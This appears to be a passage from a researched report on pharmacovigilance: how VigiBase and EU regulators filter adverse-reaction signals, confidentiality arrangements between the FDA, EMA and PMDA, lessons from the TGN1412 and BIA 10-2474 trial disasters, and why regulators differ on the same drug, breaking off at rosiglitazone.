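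Few suspicions become published signals. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Annual report July 2019 – June 2020* says the Centre published 20 that year, when VigiBase already contained more than 20 million reports. The Centre's *Signal library*, a public collection of the signals that have appeared in WHO's newsletter since 2012, warns that later information might change the conclusions.

Some publishers of signals are less selective. Sartori, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Signals of Adverse Drug Reactions Communicated by Pharmacovigilance Stakeholders*, reviewed signals from regulators, companies, academics and others. Most included evidence about timing and about what happened when patients stopped or restarted the drug, but few publications clearly explained how they had assessed causation. Sartori and colleagues also worried about the growing number of statistical flags that researchers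 publish without any clinical assessment. A regulator who reads one of these has to do the whole assessment.

Signals may also give doctors little practical help. In 2026 Sartori and others checked 627 signals for instructions on how to prevent, reduce or monitor the harm, and found that the instructions for prevention were seldom complete. Doctors could learn from such a signal that a drug may damage the liver, but not which patients should avoid it.

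### Weaknesses in the reports

The IC compares reports with other reports because VigiBase has no count of the people who took each drug. Twelve cases of liver failure would be alarming among 12,000 users and much less so among 12 million, but the IC would be 3.6 either way if the report counts were the same. A high IC is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not measure how likely a patient is to suffer the harm. To estimate that, a regulator needs other data, such as medical records or prescription figures.

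Doctors also leave many reactions unreported. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of UMC's podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that this is because doctors care most about the patient in front of them, and reporting does little for that patient. He disagrees with the usual explanation that doctors are too busy. He proposes making it easier to record reactions in the patient's own electronic health record, where the information would be useful to the next doctor.

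If doctors everywhere reported half as many reactions of every kind, the IC would change little. The example would have 6 observed reports and 0.25 expected, giving an IC of 3.1, and the computer would still flag it. Uneven reporting distorts the IC more. Doctors are more likely to report reactions to new drugs than to old ones, and dramatic reactions than common complaints such as tiredness. A drug that slightly raises the risk of heart attacks in elderly patients is especially hard to detect, because many of them would have heart attacks anyway and their doctors have no reason to suspect the drug.

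Publicity can distort the figures in either direction. News about a reaction to a drug encourages people to report that reaction, so reports rise even if injuries do not. Lawsuits can have the same effect. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that lawyers submitted 2.5% of the reports in the FDA's main database, excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports.

A surge of reports about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect specialists call masking. Suppose a scare about a different medicine raised the total number of liver failure reports from 10,000 to 200,000. The expected number for the new drug would rise from 0.5 to about 10, so its 12 reports would no longer stand out. The IC would fall to about 0.3, with a lower limit below zero. Masking became a practical concern during the pandemic, and COVID-19 vaccines now account for 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase. Analysts can remove those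 reports before running the calculation, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did, but they have to know which product is causing the masking.

Duplicates are another source of false flags. A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case. If the 12 reports described only three people, the lower limit would drop below zero and the flag would disappear. It is hard to know how common duplicates are, because counts vary widely. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed 2.9 million reports from VigiBase, about 7%, because their contents matched those of other reports. UMC's method had identified only 667,322 suspected duplicates among 33.2 million reports in December 2022, about 2%, according to *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*. The two counts cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from how closely reports must match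 to be treated as duplicates. A strict rule may miss some duplicates, but loosening it may discard reports about different patients.

Many reports also lack details that reviewers need. About a quarter of those in VigiBase omit the patient's age, and only about 6% give the patient's weight, which could show whether the dose was too high. Reviewers can ask the national centre for more information, but the doctor may not remember the case or may never have had the details.

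### How Europe filtered its suspicions in 2025

The EU's process has more formal stages than UMC's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) lists them as detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action. Validation checks whether the evidence justifies looking further. For a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, the EMA's staff usually validate the signal, and then a PRAC member responsible for the medicine has to confirm it. For other medicines, the national regulators have divided 1,695 active substances among themselves, so that one country watches each substance on behalf of the rest.

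In 2025 the EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the others came from scientific articles. By the end of the year the staff had closed 894 of the 1,201 without validating a signal. They were still reviewing 175 and had put 99 under monitoring. The remaining 33, fewer than 3%, went to PRAC.

PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. Of these, 33 came from the EMA and were among the 1,201. National regulators had validated the other 27 through their own monitoring. Nobody has published a comparable count of the suspicions that national regulators looked at and dropped, so the pass rate for Europe as a whole is unknown.

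PRAC recommended changes to the product information for 26 of the 60 signals. Some of the reactions were minor, such as eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib, and others were potentially fatal, such as circulatory shock after the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. For 12 signals, including a suspected link between high doses of folic acid and cancer, PRAC decided that routine monitoring was enough. Another 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year.

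The last signal concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It led to a referral, the EU procedure for a common assessment that can bind every member state. It was the only one of the 60 signals to lead to a referral in 2025, though some of the unfinished ones still could.

Companies submit most of the reports but contributed surprisingly few signals. Under a trial scheme that began in 2018, makers of certain medicines had to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signal they validated. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 separate notifications. They considered 13 valid, and one reached PRAC. The Commission ended the requirement for separate notifications in 2025.

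That record suggests that Europe would have missed very little if regulators alone had searched the database. It does not show that companies hide what they find. They can also raise a concern in their periodic safety reports, and some of their notifications may have duplicated work regulators were already doing.

### How early the warnings come

No published study appears to have measured how often UMC's signals came before regulatory action, or by how many months. Such a measurement would strengthen the case for pooling, but it would be difficult to make because a regulator that acted after a signal might have done so on its own evidence. The comparison would also have to include dangers that regulators found first and UMC missed.

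There is some evidence that the statistical method can save time. The EMA cites a 2010 study in which Alvarez and colleagues looked back at EudraVigilance to see whether screening could have revealed known reactions earlier. The EMA takes this and similar research as proof that analysing large collections of reports leads to timely detection. However, the research does not show how much Europe gains from using a worldwide pool as well as its own database.

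The EMA's figures suggest that direct warnings from abroad play a small part in Europe. About 48 of the potential signals it reviewed in 2025, or 4%, came from cooperation with regulators and other bodies elsewhere, including UMC, the FDA, Health Canada and Japan's PMDA, up from 1% in 2024. These figures count only suspicions that began with a notification from outside, so they leave out the times European regulators consult VigiBase to investigate a risk they already suspect.

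The EMA also has an advantage over most regulators, because companies already send it more than a million reports a year from outside Europe. For a small country's regulator, which has no such collection, VigiBase may be the only practical way to check whether a handful of local cases are part of a wider pattern. Europe's experience therefore probably understates how useful the pool is to most members.

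### Missing reports and the American exit

VigiBase covers nearly every country, but unevenly. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, about 44% of its reports come from the Americas and only 1.6% from WHO's African region, which has about a seventh of the world's people. A reaction that occurred mainly in Africa, perhaps because a drug interacted badly with a common malaria treatment, could go unnoticed for years. Statistical methods cannot correct for this because they can only find patterns in the reports VigiBase receives.

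The World Health Assembly addressed this problem in May 2026 with resolution WHA79.11, on "smart, efficient pharmacovigilance". According to WHO, it urges member states to strengthen their monitoring systems, train more staff, and use digital tools and data from routine medical care. WHO and UMC had already done some of this work in October 2025, when they trained more than 60 people in Eritrea to use VigiMobile, a phone app that replaces paper forms for reporting reactions. However, the resolution does not make the quarterly reporting target binding, and training alone will not help if doctors see no reason to report.

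The United States had left WHO by the time the Assembly met. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported for Euronews that its membership ended on 22 January 2026. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, announced that day in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that the withdrawal was complete. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that HHS would work with WHO only as needed to finish leaving, and would deal directly with other countries instead.

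No public source shows whether American reports still reach VigiBase. The United States could in principle leave WHO and keep sending them, because UMC is an independent foundation and the Programme has its own membership. *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, notes that the Programme's members include regions and territories as well as countries. But UMC runs the Programme for WHO, and the department's promise to limit its dealings with WHO could easily extend to sending these reports. The count by Panajotovikj and Mestres stops three weeks before the withdrawal, so it can't show whether reports continued afterward.

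After removing duplicates, they found that about 11.1 million reports in VigiBase were also in the FDA's main drug database and 1.3 million were also in the American vaccine database, together about 31% of VigiBase. Not all of these reports are American, since companies also send the FDA reports from abroad, but the United States is clearly one of the largest contributors. If American reports stopped arriving, those already in Uppsala would presumably stay there, so the loss would build up gradually and affect new drugs most.

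If every count in the liver failure example fell by a third, there would be 8 observed reports and about 0.33 expected. The IC would be about 3.4, with a lower limit of 2.2, so the computer would still flag the drug. But many new drugs go on sale first in the United States. If 10 of the 12 cases were American, along with the same share of the drug's other reports, losing the American reports would leave only two cases. The lower limit would then be about −0.5, and UMC's screening would miss the problem.

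European regulators would have some protection, because companies must still report serious American cases to EudraVigilance if the medicine is authorised in Europe. The EMA has no legal duty to pass those cases to WHO, so regulators elsewhere would not automatically benefit. They could still read the FDA's quarterly list of potential signals of serious risk newly identified in its own database. A regulator in Ghana could learn from that list that the FDA was investigating whether a drug causes liver failure, but it could not combine the American cases with its own as easily as it can in VigiBase.

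## Confidentiality arrangements between regulators

The FDA's public list names a drug and the harm it might cause but leaves out the details of the cases, the company's unpublished studies and the reviewers' drafts. Another regulator can get these from the FDA if it has promised in writing to keep them secret. Regulators call this promise a confidentiality arrangement, or a confidentiality commitment in American usage.

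An FDA staff guide gives examples of the information these promises protect: companies' confidential commercial information, trade secrets, personal details, and the agency's own unfinished decisions. Companies worry about the first two because a rival could profit from them. The unfinished decisions are sensitive because, if news leaked that a regulator was thinking of suspending a heart drug, patients might stop taking it before anyone had established that it was dangerous.

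### What American law lets the FDA share

*Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives a foreign official the same standing as any member of the public unless an exception applies. If the FDA gave a document to a Canadian regulator without an exception, anyone else could request it too. The FDA widened the exceptions in the 1990s, arguing that exchanging non-public information would help remove contradictory requirements and spare companies from satisfying similar rules twice.

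The exception for confidential commercial information has three conditions. The foreign regulator must show in writing that its own law allows it to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose the information without the company's written permission or the FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. Finally, an FDA official must find a reason for sharing. The company's consent is one possible reason, but it is not required if the foreign government's having the information would serve public health.

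A company cannot stop one regulator from warning another. If unpublished trial results suggested that a new drug caused liver failure, the FDA could send them to Health Canada without asking the manufacturer. But Health Canada could not publish them unless the manufacturer or the FDA agreed.

Trade secrets about manufacturing have stronger protection. For years the FDA generally needed the company's written authorisation to share them, which could complicate a safety investigation. If an impurity from one production step was poisoning patients, for example, a foreign regulator might need to know exactly how the company made the drug.

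Congress loosened this restriction in 2012. Section 708 of the drug law (U.S. Code, *Title 21*) lets the FDA give trade secrets to a foreign government once its Commissioner certifies that the government can protect them. The Commissioner cannot delegate that decision. The FDA may then share certain inspection findings. It may also share other trade secrets during an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that one may be needed, if the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that the drug has a "reasonable probability" of causing death or serious harm. This standard seems higher than the one for a safety signal, which only has to be likely enough to be worth checking.

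The same amendment also lets the FDA refuse a freedom-of-information request for a foreign regulator's warning about a dangerous drug, if that regulator volunteered the warning on condition of secrecy under a written agreement. This protection ends on the date set in the agreement, or after 36 months if the agreement sets none, though the ordinary exemptions for commercial secrets still apply. It does not allow the agency to withhold information from Congress or defy a US court.

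### Promises without legal force

The European Commission, the EMA and the FDA exchanged letters setting up their first confidentiality arrangement on 12 September 2003. Until 2017, the FDA removed trade secrets from its inspection reports before sending them to Europe, the EMA told Pink Sheet, a trade publication. EMA's *EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* therefore overstates what the early arrangement achieved when it says the regulators could send each other commercially confidential papers without blacking anything out.

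The 2003 arrangement was a two-year trial. The FDA's *Extension of Confidentiality Arrangement* (2005) records that the three bodies assessed it, found it "a useful tool" and extended it for five years, but gives no examples or figures. The EMA and the FDA exchanged further letters in 2010.

EMA's *Implementation Plan for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2007) describes the exchange in more detail. The agencies swapped lists of applications every quarter and held calls on drug safety. Between calls, they agreed to answer urgent questions within 24 hours, "expedited" ones within four working days, and all others within two weeks. They also planned to tell each other about important safety decisions before announcing them. On the American side, this applied to any action at least as serious as a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label.

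The plan covered product-specific information only for medicines that had gone through the EU's central procedure or were the subject of a referral or arbitration. This left out most generics and many older drugs.

The most important current agreement dates from August 2017. In it, the Commission's health department and the EMA certify that they will protect what the FDA sends them, and the FDA notes that its Commissioner has certified them to receive trade secrets. The agreement covers medicines before and after they go on sale and has no end date.

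The arrangement is also not legally binding. The signatories state that they do not intend it to create rights or obligations "under international or other law". If the EMA leaked an American document, the FDA could not sue it for breaking the agreement. But according to the text, a public disclosure "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation. National secrecy laws still apply to individual officials, and an FDA employee who leaks a trade secret can be prosecuted.

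The European promise is limited because the public has a legal right of access to documents that EU bodies hold. That right has exceptions, including one for commercial interests, but the EU's Court of Justice decides how broadly they apply. The Commission and the EMA therefore promise only to rely on any suitable exception "in good faith". If a court or parliament demands an American document, they will try to tell the FDA and have the document handled in confidence.

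The EMA can pass on most non-public FDA information to EU national regulators under its existing agreement with them, but it can pass on trade secrets only to those that have their own suitable arrangement with the FDA. In *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, Brennan (2017) reported the FDA's clarification that it had to sign an agreement with each country before sharing unredacted inspection reports. Britain, which has since left the EU, has a separate commitment, set out in the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*.

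Japan has arrangements with both. In September 2004 the FDA signed a commitment to protect the PMDA's information. On 23 July 2026 it signed a much more detailed one, the *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, which covers Japan's health ministry as well as the PMDA. In it the FDA promises to meet US government cybersecurity standards, destroy Japanese information it no longer needs, and report any suspected leak within one day of discovering it. It also records that the PMDA and the ministry's drug-safety bureau may now receive American trade secrets. On the same day another bureau of the ministry signed a similar commitment to the FDA. Like the European text, the FDA's new commitment creates no legal obligations.

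Japan's arrangement with the EU began on 2 February 2007 and was to last five years, according to the EMA's (2012) letter to Japanese officials. EMA's *Japan* dates the last renewal to 2013, again for five years. That term would have ended in 2018, and the EMA does not explain on what basis the arrangement has continued. The two agencies evidently still treat it as in force, because they exchange confidential information every month.

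### The Pharmacovigilance Cluster

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and foreign regulators discuss drug safety in the Pharmacovigilance Cluster, a regular confidential call. The EMA uses "cluster" for any standing group in which its experts and foreign regulators discuss a particular subject. The first cluster, on cancer drugs, began in 2004.

The EMA and the FDA announced the Pharmacovigilance Cluster in February 2014. They had discussed drug safety by telephone for years, so the main change was that the calls became monthly and more systematic. The EMA now gives 2013 as the founding year, perhaps because the calls started before the announcement. An EMA spokeswoman said the group would exchange information and not develop policy (Macdonald, 2014, *EMA and FDA to start monthly transatlantic drug safety teleconferences*). Canada and Japan attended only as observers at first, according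 to Applied Clinical Trials.

They have since become full participants. The current version of the rules, EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026), dates from 28 January 2026 and lists the EMA, the FDA, Health Canada and the PMDA as core members. The EMA and the FDA co-chair the calls, and both must agree before another regulator can observe. The FDA also lists Australia and Switzerland as participants, but they are not core members. Britain's MHRA is on neither list, although EMA's *Cluster activities* shows it taking part in other groups, including those on generic drugs and medicines in pregnancy.

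The calls last up to two hours and usually take place on a Wednesday between PRAC's monthly meetings. This timing lets European officials tell their partners what PRAC has just discussed and hear from them before it meets again. Any member can propose a topic the week before, and the four members agree on an agenda, normally of no more than six topics. They can also add an urgent topic shortly before the call, arrange a separate call, or deal with a matter in writing.

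Six topics in two hours allow about 20 minutes for each. PRAC meets every month except August, so the Cluster can discuss roughly 65 topics a year. That is close to the 60 signals PRAC assessed in 2025, but PRAC also reviews companies' periodic reports, safety studies and referrals, and the other three agencies have their own concerns. The members therefore choose topics of major relevance to all four agencies. A problem with a drug sold only in Japan and Canada would probably need a separate conversation.

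Advance notice is probably the most valuable thing the members exchange. Before they decide on an action or announce it, they tell each other what they expect to do and what they plan to say publicly. For example, if the FDA tells the EMA two weeks before it adds a boxed warning on liver failure to a drug's label, the EMA can search EudraVigilance for European cases and prepare answers for doctors and journalists before patients read the news.

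The EMA could not announce the American plan, because members may not disclose anything from the calls without prior authorisation from the agency that provided it. The rules do not prevent the EMA from using European reports to warn European doctors, though it might struggle to explain its sudden interest in the drug without revealing what prompted that interest.

The Cluster mainly aims to support each member's own assessment and to help members coordinate the timing of decisions and announcements, but it cannot require anyone to act.

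The Cluster also keeps few records. After each call, the members write short action points and enter them in a tracking table. The only other documents they produce specifically for the calls are agendas, though they can share existing assessment reports. (The rules also mention "meeting minutes" but don't explain how these would differ from the action points.) The members also prepare an annual report on the Cluster's activities, which only the participants receive.

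The rules are dated six days after the United States left WHO. The FDA's regular talks with Europe, Canada and Japan evidently did not depend on WHO membership, though it was unclear whether other kinds of health cooperation did. The date is weaker evidence that the talks will last, because officials had probably drafted most of the text before the withdrawal took effect, and the rules do not show how often the members have called each other since or how frank they have been.

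The commitments American and Japanese officials signed in July are better evidence, because they came six months after the withdrawal and went further than the earlier ones. They also fit the American health department's stated plan to deal directly with other countries. But none of these texts obliges the FDA to share information. A Commissioner who wanted to end the exchange could tell staff to stop proposing topics, and outsiders might not notice for a long time.

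### A dangerous drug in London

The Cluster deals mostly with drugs already on sale. The closest medical parallel to a danger found in an unreleased AI model is one found in an experimental drug, when only the company, its contractors and perhaps one regulator have seen the evidence. Two disasters in early trials show how much confidential sharing can achieve at that stage.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells, and its German developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat immune diseases and leukaemia. Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* (2007) reports that six men received the drug and two a placebo. Within minutes of the first infusion, the men on the drug began to fall ill as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemicals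 that drive inflammation. All six needed intensive care, and all survived.

TeGenero had set the starting dose at a small fraction of the amount that seemed harmless in monkeys. The British regulator had seen the application and authorised the trial. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reported that a government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff concluded that the laboratory and animal studies met the rules but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans".

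The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, according to *TGN1412*, a review of the case. TeGenero had also done too few tests on human cells. Scientists investigating the disaster later developed laboratory tests that could reveal the reaction. The NZ Herald reported that Stephen Inglis, who directed Britain's institute for biological standards, said such a test "would have rung alarm bells" and might have led to a lower dose. These tests did not exist before the trial, so no regulator could have shared their results.

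Secrecy may still have played a part in the disaster. About ten years earlier, a researcher had given one person antibodies that acted partly on the same receptor as TGN1412, and the person had become ill. The researcher had not published the result, and it did not emerge until after the trial. The treatment was not identical, and a single case might not have stopped the London trial, but it would have been a good reason to give the drug to one man first and wait, rather than to all six within a couple of hours, as the organisers did.

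A confidentiality arrangement would not have helped much with this, because regulators could share only the information they had. Duff's group therefore looked beyond regulators. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the group's interim report noted that the EU had just created a database of unexpected serious reactions in trials, but that nobody had access to information about past trials halted for safety reasons. The final report called for an open-access database covering certain high-risk first trials, according to FDAnews' *UK Commission Calls for New Phase I Clinical Trial Rules*.

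The recommendations on how to run trials had the clearest effect. Duff's group advised that in such trials one person should receive the first dose, and that enough time should pass for any reaction to appear before anyone else is dosed. In 2007 the EMA published a guideline on identifying and reducing the risks of first trials in humans. The British government promised a new expert body to examine high-risk trials, and the health minister, Andy Burnham, pledged "every effort" to improve the sharing of information at home and abroad.

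### A dangerous drug in Rennes

Ten years later the information problem remained. In January 2016 the company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, for the Portuguese drug maker Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's natural cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. Earlier volunteers had taken 20 mg a day for ten days without any sign of brain damage, and the next group took 50 mg a day.

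One man in this group went to hospital on the evening of his fifth dose. The other volunteers received their sixth dose the next morning, and the man fell into a coma that day. Biotrial and Bial stopped the trial and told the French medicines agency, ANSM, three days later, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. The man died, and five other volunteers needed hospital treatment. Scans indicated brain injuries in four of those five.

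ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by an independent panel the agency appointed to explain the accident, concludes that the most likely cause was the drug binding to something in the brain other than its target, after building up over several days.

Some of the evidence for caution came from the trial itself. Researchers had predicted from animal studies that people would need between 10 and 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but about 5 mg was almost enough. The final group, on 50 mg, was therefore taking roughly ten times the useful dose. The trial was also moving too quickly to make use of its own results. When the 50 mg group began, the latest available measurements of how the drug behaved in the blood came from volunteers on 10 mg.

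Other evidence came from comparison with rival drugs. Drug companies had developed more than ten FAAH blockers, and BIA 10-2474 was unusually poor at targeting FAAH alone. It began to affect other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for one of Pfizer's drugs. Bial had tested its drug against only a handful of other enzymes.

ANSM and an ethics committee had reviewed the application before the trial. The panel found that the application met the rules and did not suggest any particular danger. But Bial's main reference document contained mistranslations and numerical errors, and Bial had deleted results showing that a comparison drug worked better. A confidentiality arrangement would have let ANSM send this document to other regulators, but they would have received the same errors.

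The panel wanted reviewers to have more to compare the drug with, so it called for a European and international debate on access to data from current and past first-in-human trials, "notwithstanding industrial property considerations". Comparison would have made the drug's lack of precision easier to see, but it might also have reassured reviewers, because other FAAH blockers had caused no such injuries, even at high repeated doses. The trial itself could have used stronger safeguards: smaller dose increases, waiting for results, and withholding the sixth dose while a volunteer was in hospital.

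Confidential exchange was more useful after the accident. Within two weeks of the man's collapse, the FDA announced it would work with the EMA and ANSM and review safety information on the FAAH blockers being tested in the United States. The FDA could compare files from several competing companies, which none of those companies could do. The Pharma Letter's *Investigational drugs in the USA related to BIA 10-2474* (2016) reported that in August the FDA concluded, using information from the two European agencies, that BIA 10-2474 had a "unique toxicity" that did not extend to the other drugs. If the danger had come from blocking FAAH itself, the same exchange could have protected volunteers in American trials.

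The EMA later revised its 2007 guideline, with proposals that concentrated on dosing, laboratory and animal data, and trial design, according to Pink Sheet. Twice in ten years, experts investigating a disaster had asked for wider access to early trial results, and the main European response was to change how companies conduct the trials. That was probably the right priority, but it did not give a reviewer assessing a new drug a way to find out about a similar one that had failed at another company.

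### The dispute over secrecy

Scientists outside the regulators were frustrated that they could learn so little about the Rennes trial. Daniele Piomelli, an American expert on the body's cannabis-like substances, complained that without adequate information it was "impossible to advance any realistic theory about causes of toxicity", according to Bionity's *French drug trial details murky, should not influence future cannabinoid research*. The FDA later reached a reassuring conclusion, but outsiders could not repeat its comparison because they had no access to the confidential files.

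Researchers have had similar arguments with regulators about drugs already on the market. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the full trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman sided with the researchers in 2010, and the EMA released the reports and adopted a more open policy. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the agency's right to release such reports over a company's objection. A company that wants to keep trial results secret in Europe now has to explain how their release would harm it.

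Regulators have become more open about trial reports but not about their conversations with each other. One objection to this confidentiality is that doctors and patients are the last to learn of a possible danger. If the FDA tells the EMA in March that it suspects a drug of causing liver failure but doesn't announce this until May, doctors will prescribe the drug for two months without knowing about the concern. Some patients would have chosen another treatment had they known.

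Regulators reply that they publish suspicions once they have checked them, and often before they have reached a conclusion, as the FDA does in its quarterly list of potential signals. The EMA also publishes a summary after each PRAC meeting, even an uneventful one. *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 3-6 February 2014* (2014) reported that the committee had neither started nor finished a safety referral. The EMA's screening shows that most suspicions come to nothing, and announcing all of them could frighten patients away from drugs they need. Regulators would also be less willing to share an early worry if they expected it to become public.

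This is a good reason for a short delay while officials check the evidence but a poor reason for a long one, especially if another treatment works as well. The arrangements set no limit on how long a regulator can withhold a warning from abroad. The 2007 plan had deadlines for answering another agency's questions but none for telling the public.

The second objection is that outsiders cannot check whether the system works. Regulators have not published figures on how many Cluster discussions led to a warning, how much notice members gave each other, or how often one of them learned of a partner's decision from the news. The 2007 plan called for a yearly evaluation, but by the agencies themselves.

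Congress and American courts can check the FDA by demanding documents, and European courts and parliaments can do the same with the EMA. Journalists and researchers can use freedom-of-information laws, but the exceptions cover much of what they would want. These powers work best after a scandal, when investigators know which drug to ask about. They are less useful for finding a warning that one agency sent and another ignored, because the only trace might be a line in a tracking table.

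Regulators could answer this objection without giving up confidentiality. The Cluster's members already write a report every year, and they could publish a version without the names of drugs or companies. It could give the number of topics they discussed, the time between each first warning and the public announcement, and the number of cases in which no one acted.

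## Why regulators reach different decisions on the same drug

Regulators who have read the same confidential papers can still disagree about a drug. Sharing a warning works if the other regulator gets the evidence in time to use it. Agreeing on a response is harder, because both regulators must also interpret the evidence the same way and choose the same remedy. Canada and Japan, for example, left thalidomide on sale for months after hearing of the danger.

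### How often regulators differ

In a 2019 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lucy Perry and colleagues compared all the safety advisories on prescription drugs that the regulators of Australia, Canada, the UK and the US published on their websites from 2007 to 2016. Bhasale's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Communicating post-market safety risks of medicines with regulatory safety advisories*, reprints the letter alongside related studies. Perry's team sorted the 1,441 advisories into 680 "drug-risk issues", each pairing a drug or class of drugs with one harm.

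Only 70 of the 680 issues (about 10%) drew a warning from the regulator in every country where the drug was on sale. In 416 cases (61%), only one of the four regulators issued an advisory. Britain's MHRA issued advisories for 52% of the issues that concerned drugs approved in Britain. The equivalent figures were 50% for Health Canada, 41% for the FDA and 30% for Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA).

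These numbers make regulators look more divided than they are. The study included an issue only if at least one regulator had published an advisory, so cases where all four examined a suspicion and dropped it do not count as agreement. Regulators can also warn people without issuing an advisory. Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the FDA's drug surveillance office, replied that regulators mainly announce new risks by changing a drug's label, and that each has its own criteria for adding a separate advisory (Brennan, 2019, *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*).

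Even when all four regulators warned, they did not always tell doctors the same thing. Another study in Bhasale's thesis covered advisories on the antidepressants citalopram and escitalopram, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. In all four countries, the labels changed to recommend lower doses. The American and Canadian advisories mentioned a risk of death, but the British and Australian ones did not.

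Regulators also differ in which safety changes they make to drug labels, and when. *A comparison of decision and timing of safety related labeling changes* (Hoshino and Narukawa, 2021) examined 31 new drugs that Japan and the United States had approved at about the same time. Of the 115 safety changes to the drugs' labels, both countries made 40, about 35%, and only three of those at the same time. The gaps in timing differed significantly when the adverse event reports came from a country's own patients, which suggests that regulators may respond differently to domestic cases.

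Japan also issues special warnings about serious new risks, but rarely. *Postmarket safety communications on drugs approved in Japan* (2024) counted 37 between 1997 and 2022, covering 33 drugs, seven of which eventually left the market. Perry's team counted 382 American advisories in ten years. The two studies defined a warning differently, but the gap is so wide that it must partly reflect how readily each agency issues warnings.

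Missing evidence cannot explain much of the variation within Europe. Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, followed 185 new medicines that the EMA had approved for the whole EU. They checked which warning letters and withdrawals the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators had made public. Only 20 of the 95 were published by all four, and 16 by just one. All four regulators relied on the same information from the EMA. Some of the gaps may reflect only what each agency put on its website.

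Countries also often differ on whether to withdraw a drug, which is a much bigger decision than issuing a warning. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched WHO's lists of banned drugs, regulators' websites and the medical literature, leaving out products dropped for commercial reasons. Of the 462 products, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, only 43 (9%) left the market worldwide, and 179 (39%) left it in just one country.

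Onakpoya and colleagues had no record of where each product was sold. If a company sold a drug only in France, only France could withdraw it, so the 179 must include some drugs that no two countries disagreed about. The evidence behind many withdrawals was also weak enough that reasonable people could interpret it differently. For 71% of the products, the best evidence available before the first withdrawal was case reports. That share was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008.

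### Telling the reasons apart

Two regulators may disagree about a drug because they have different data, patients or alternative treatments. They may also tolerate different amounts of risk, or one of them may be under political pressure. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but an outsider can look for the consequences of each.

Exchanging files should reduce disagreement between regulators who had different data, but not between those who already had the same evidence. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* (Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta, 2026) compared the warnings about adverse reactions that Peru and Chile published from 2014 to 2023. Both countries relied mainly on FDA alerts, yet Peru issued 100 notes and Chile 53, and they covered different products. Sending both countries more FDA alerts would probably not have closed that gap.

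Differences between patients can justify opposite decisions. *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals* lists the lung cancer drug gefitinib among treatments that left the American market but kept their approval in Japan. Gefitinib works mainly against tumours with a particular mutation, which is much more common in East Asian patients. In 2015 the FDA approved the drug again for patients with the mutation. The two countries had largely agreed about which patients it helped, but Japan had a higher proportion of them. Regulators can test whether such differences justify a disagreement by asking whether each would make the other's decision if it had the other's patients.

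A regulator that keeps a drug on the market because the only other treatment is more dangerous should also reconsider when a safer treatment becomes available.

Differences in risk tolerance are harder to prove. Officials can always cite them when other explanations fail, so they need separate evidence. A regulator that is generally more cautious should also be more cautious with other drugs. *Achieving synchrony*, an article on the difficulty of keeping safety labels aligned, points out that regulators may also weigh types of evidence differently. One might trust a large study of medical records, while another waits for a randomised trial.

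Political pressure is easiest to see when a minister announces a conclusion before the scientists have finished their assessment, or when a regulator suddenly abandons a standard it applies to every other drug. Neither proves that the decision was wrong, since politicians sometimes push regulators to do something they should have done earlier.

Regulators' decisions also depend on their legal powers. An agency that can control which patients receive a drug has a middle option between leaving it on sale and banning it.

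### Rosiglitazone

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, is a useful case because American and European regulators later decided on the same day whether it should stay on the market. It helps the body respond to insulin but can cause fluid retention and heart failure. The FDA approved it in 1999 and allowed it as a first treatment for type 2 diabetes. In 2000, the EU authorised it only for patients who had already tried another treatment or could not take one, and barred its use in people with heart failure.

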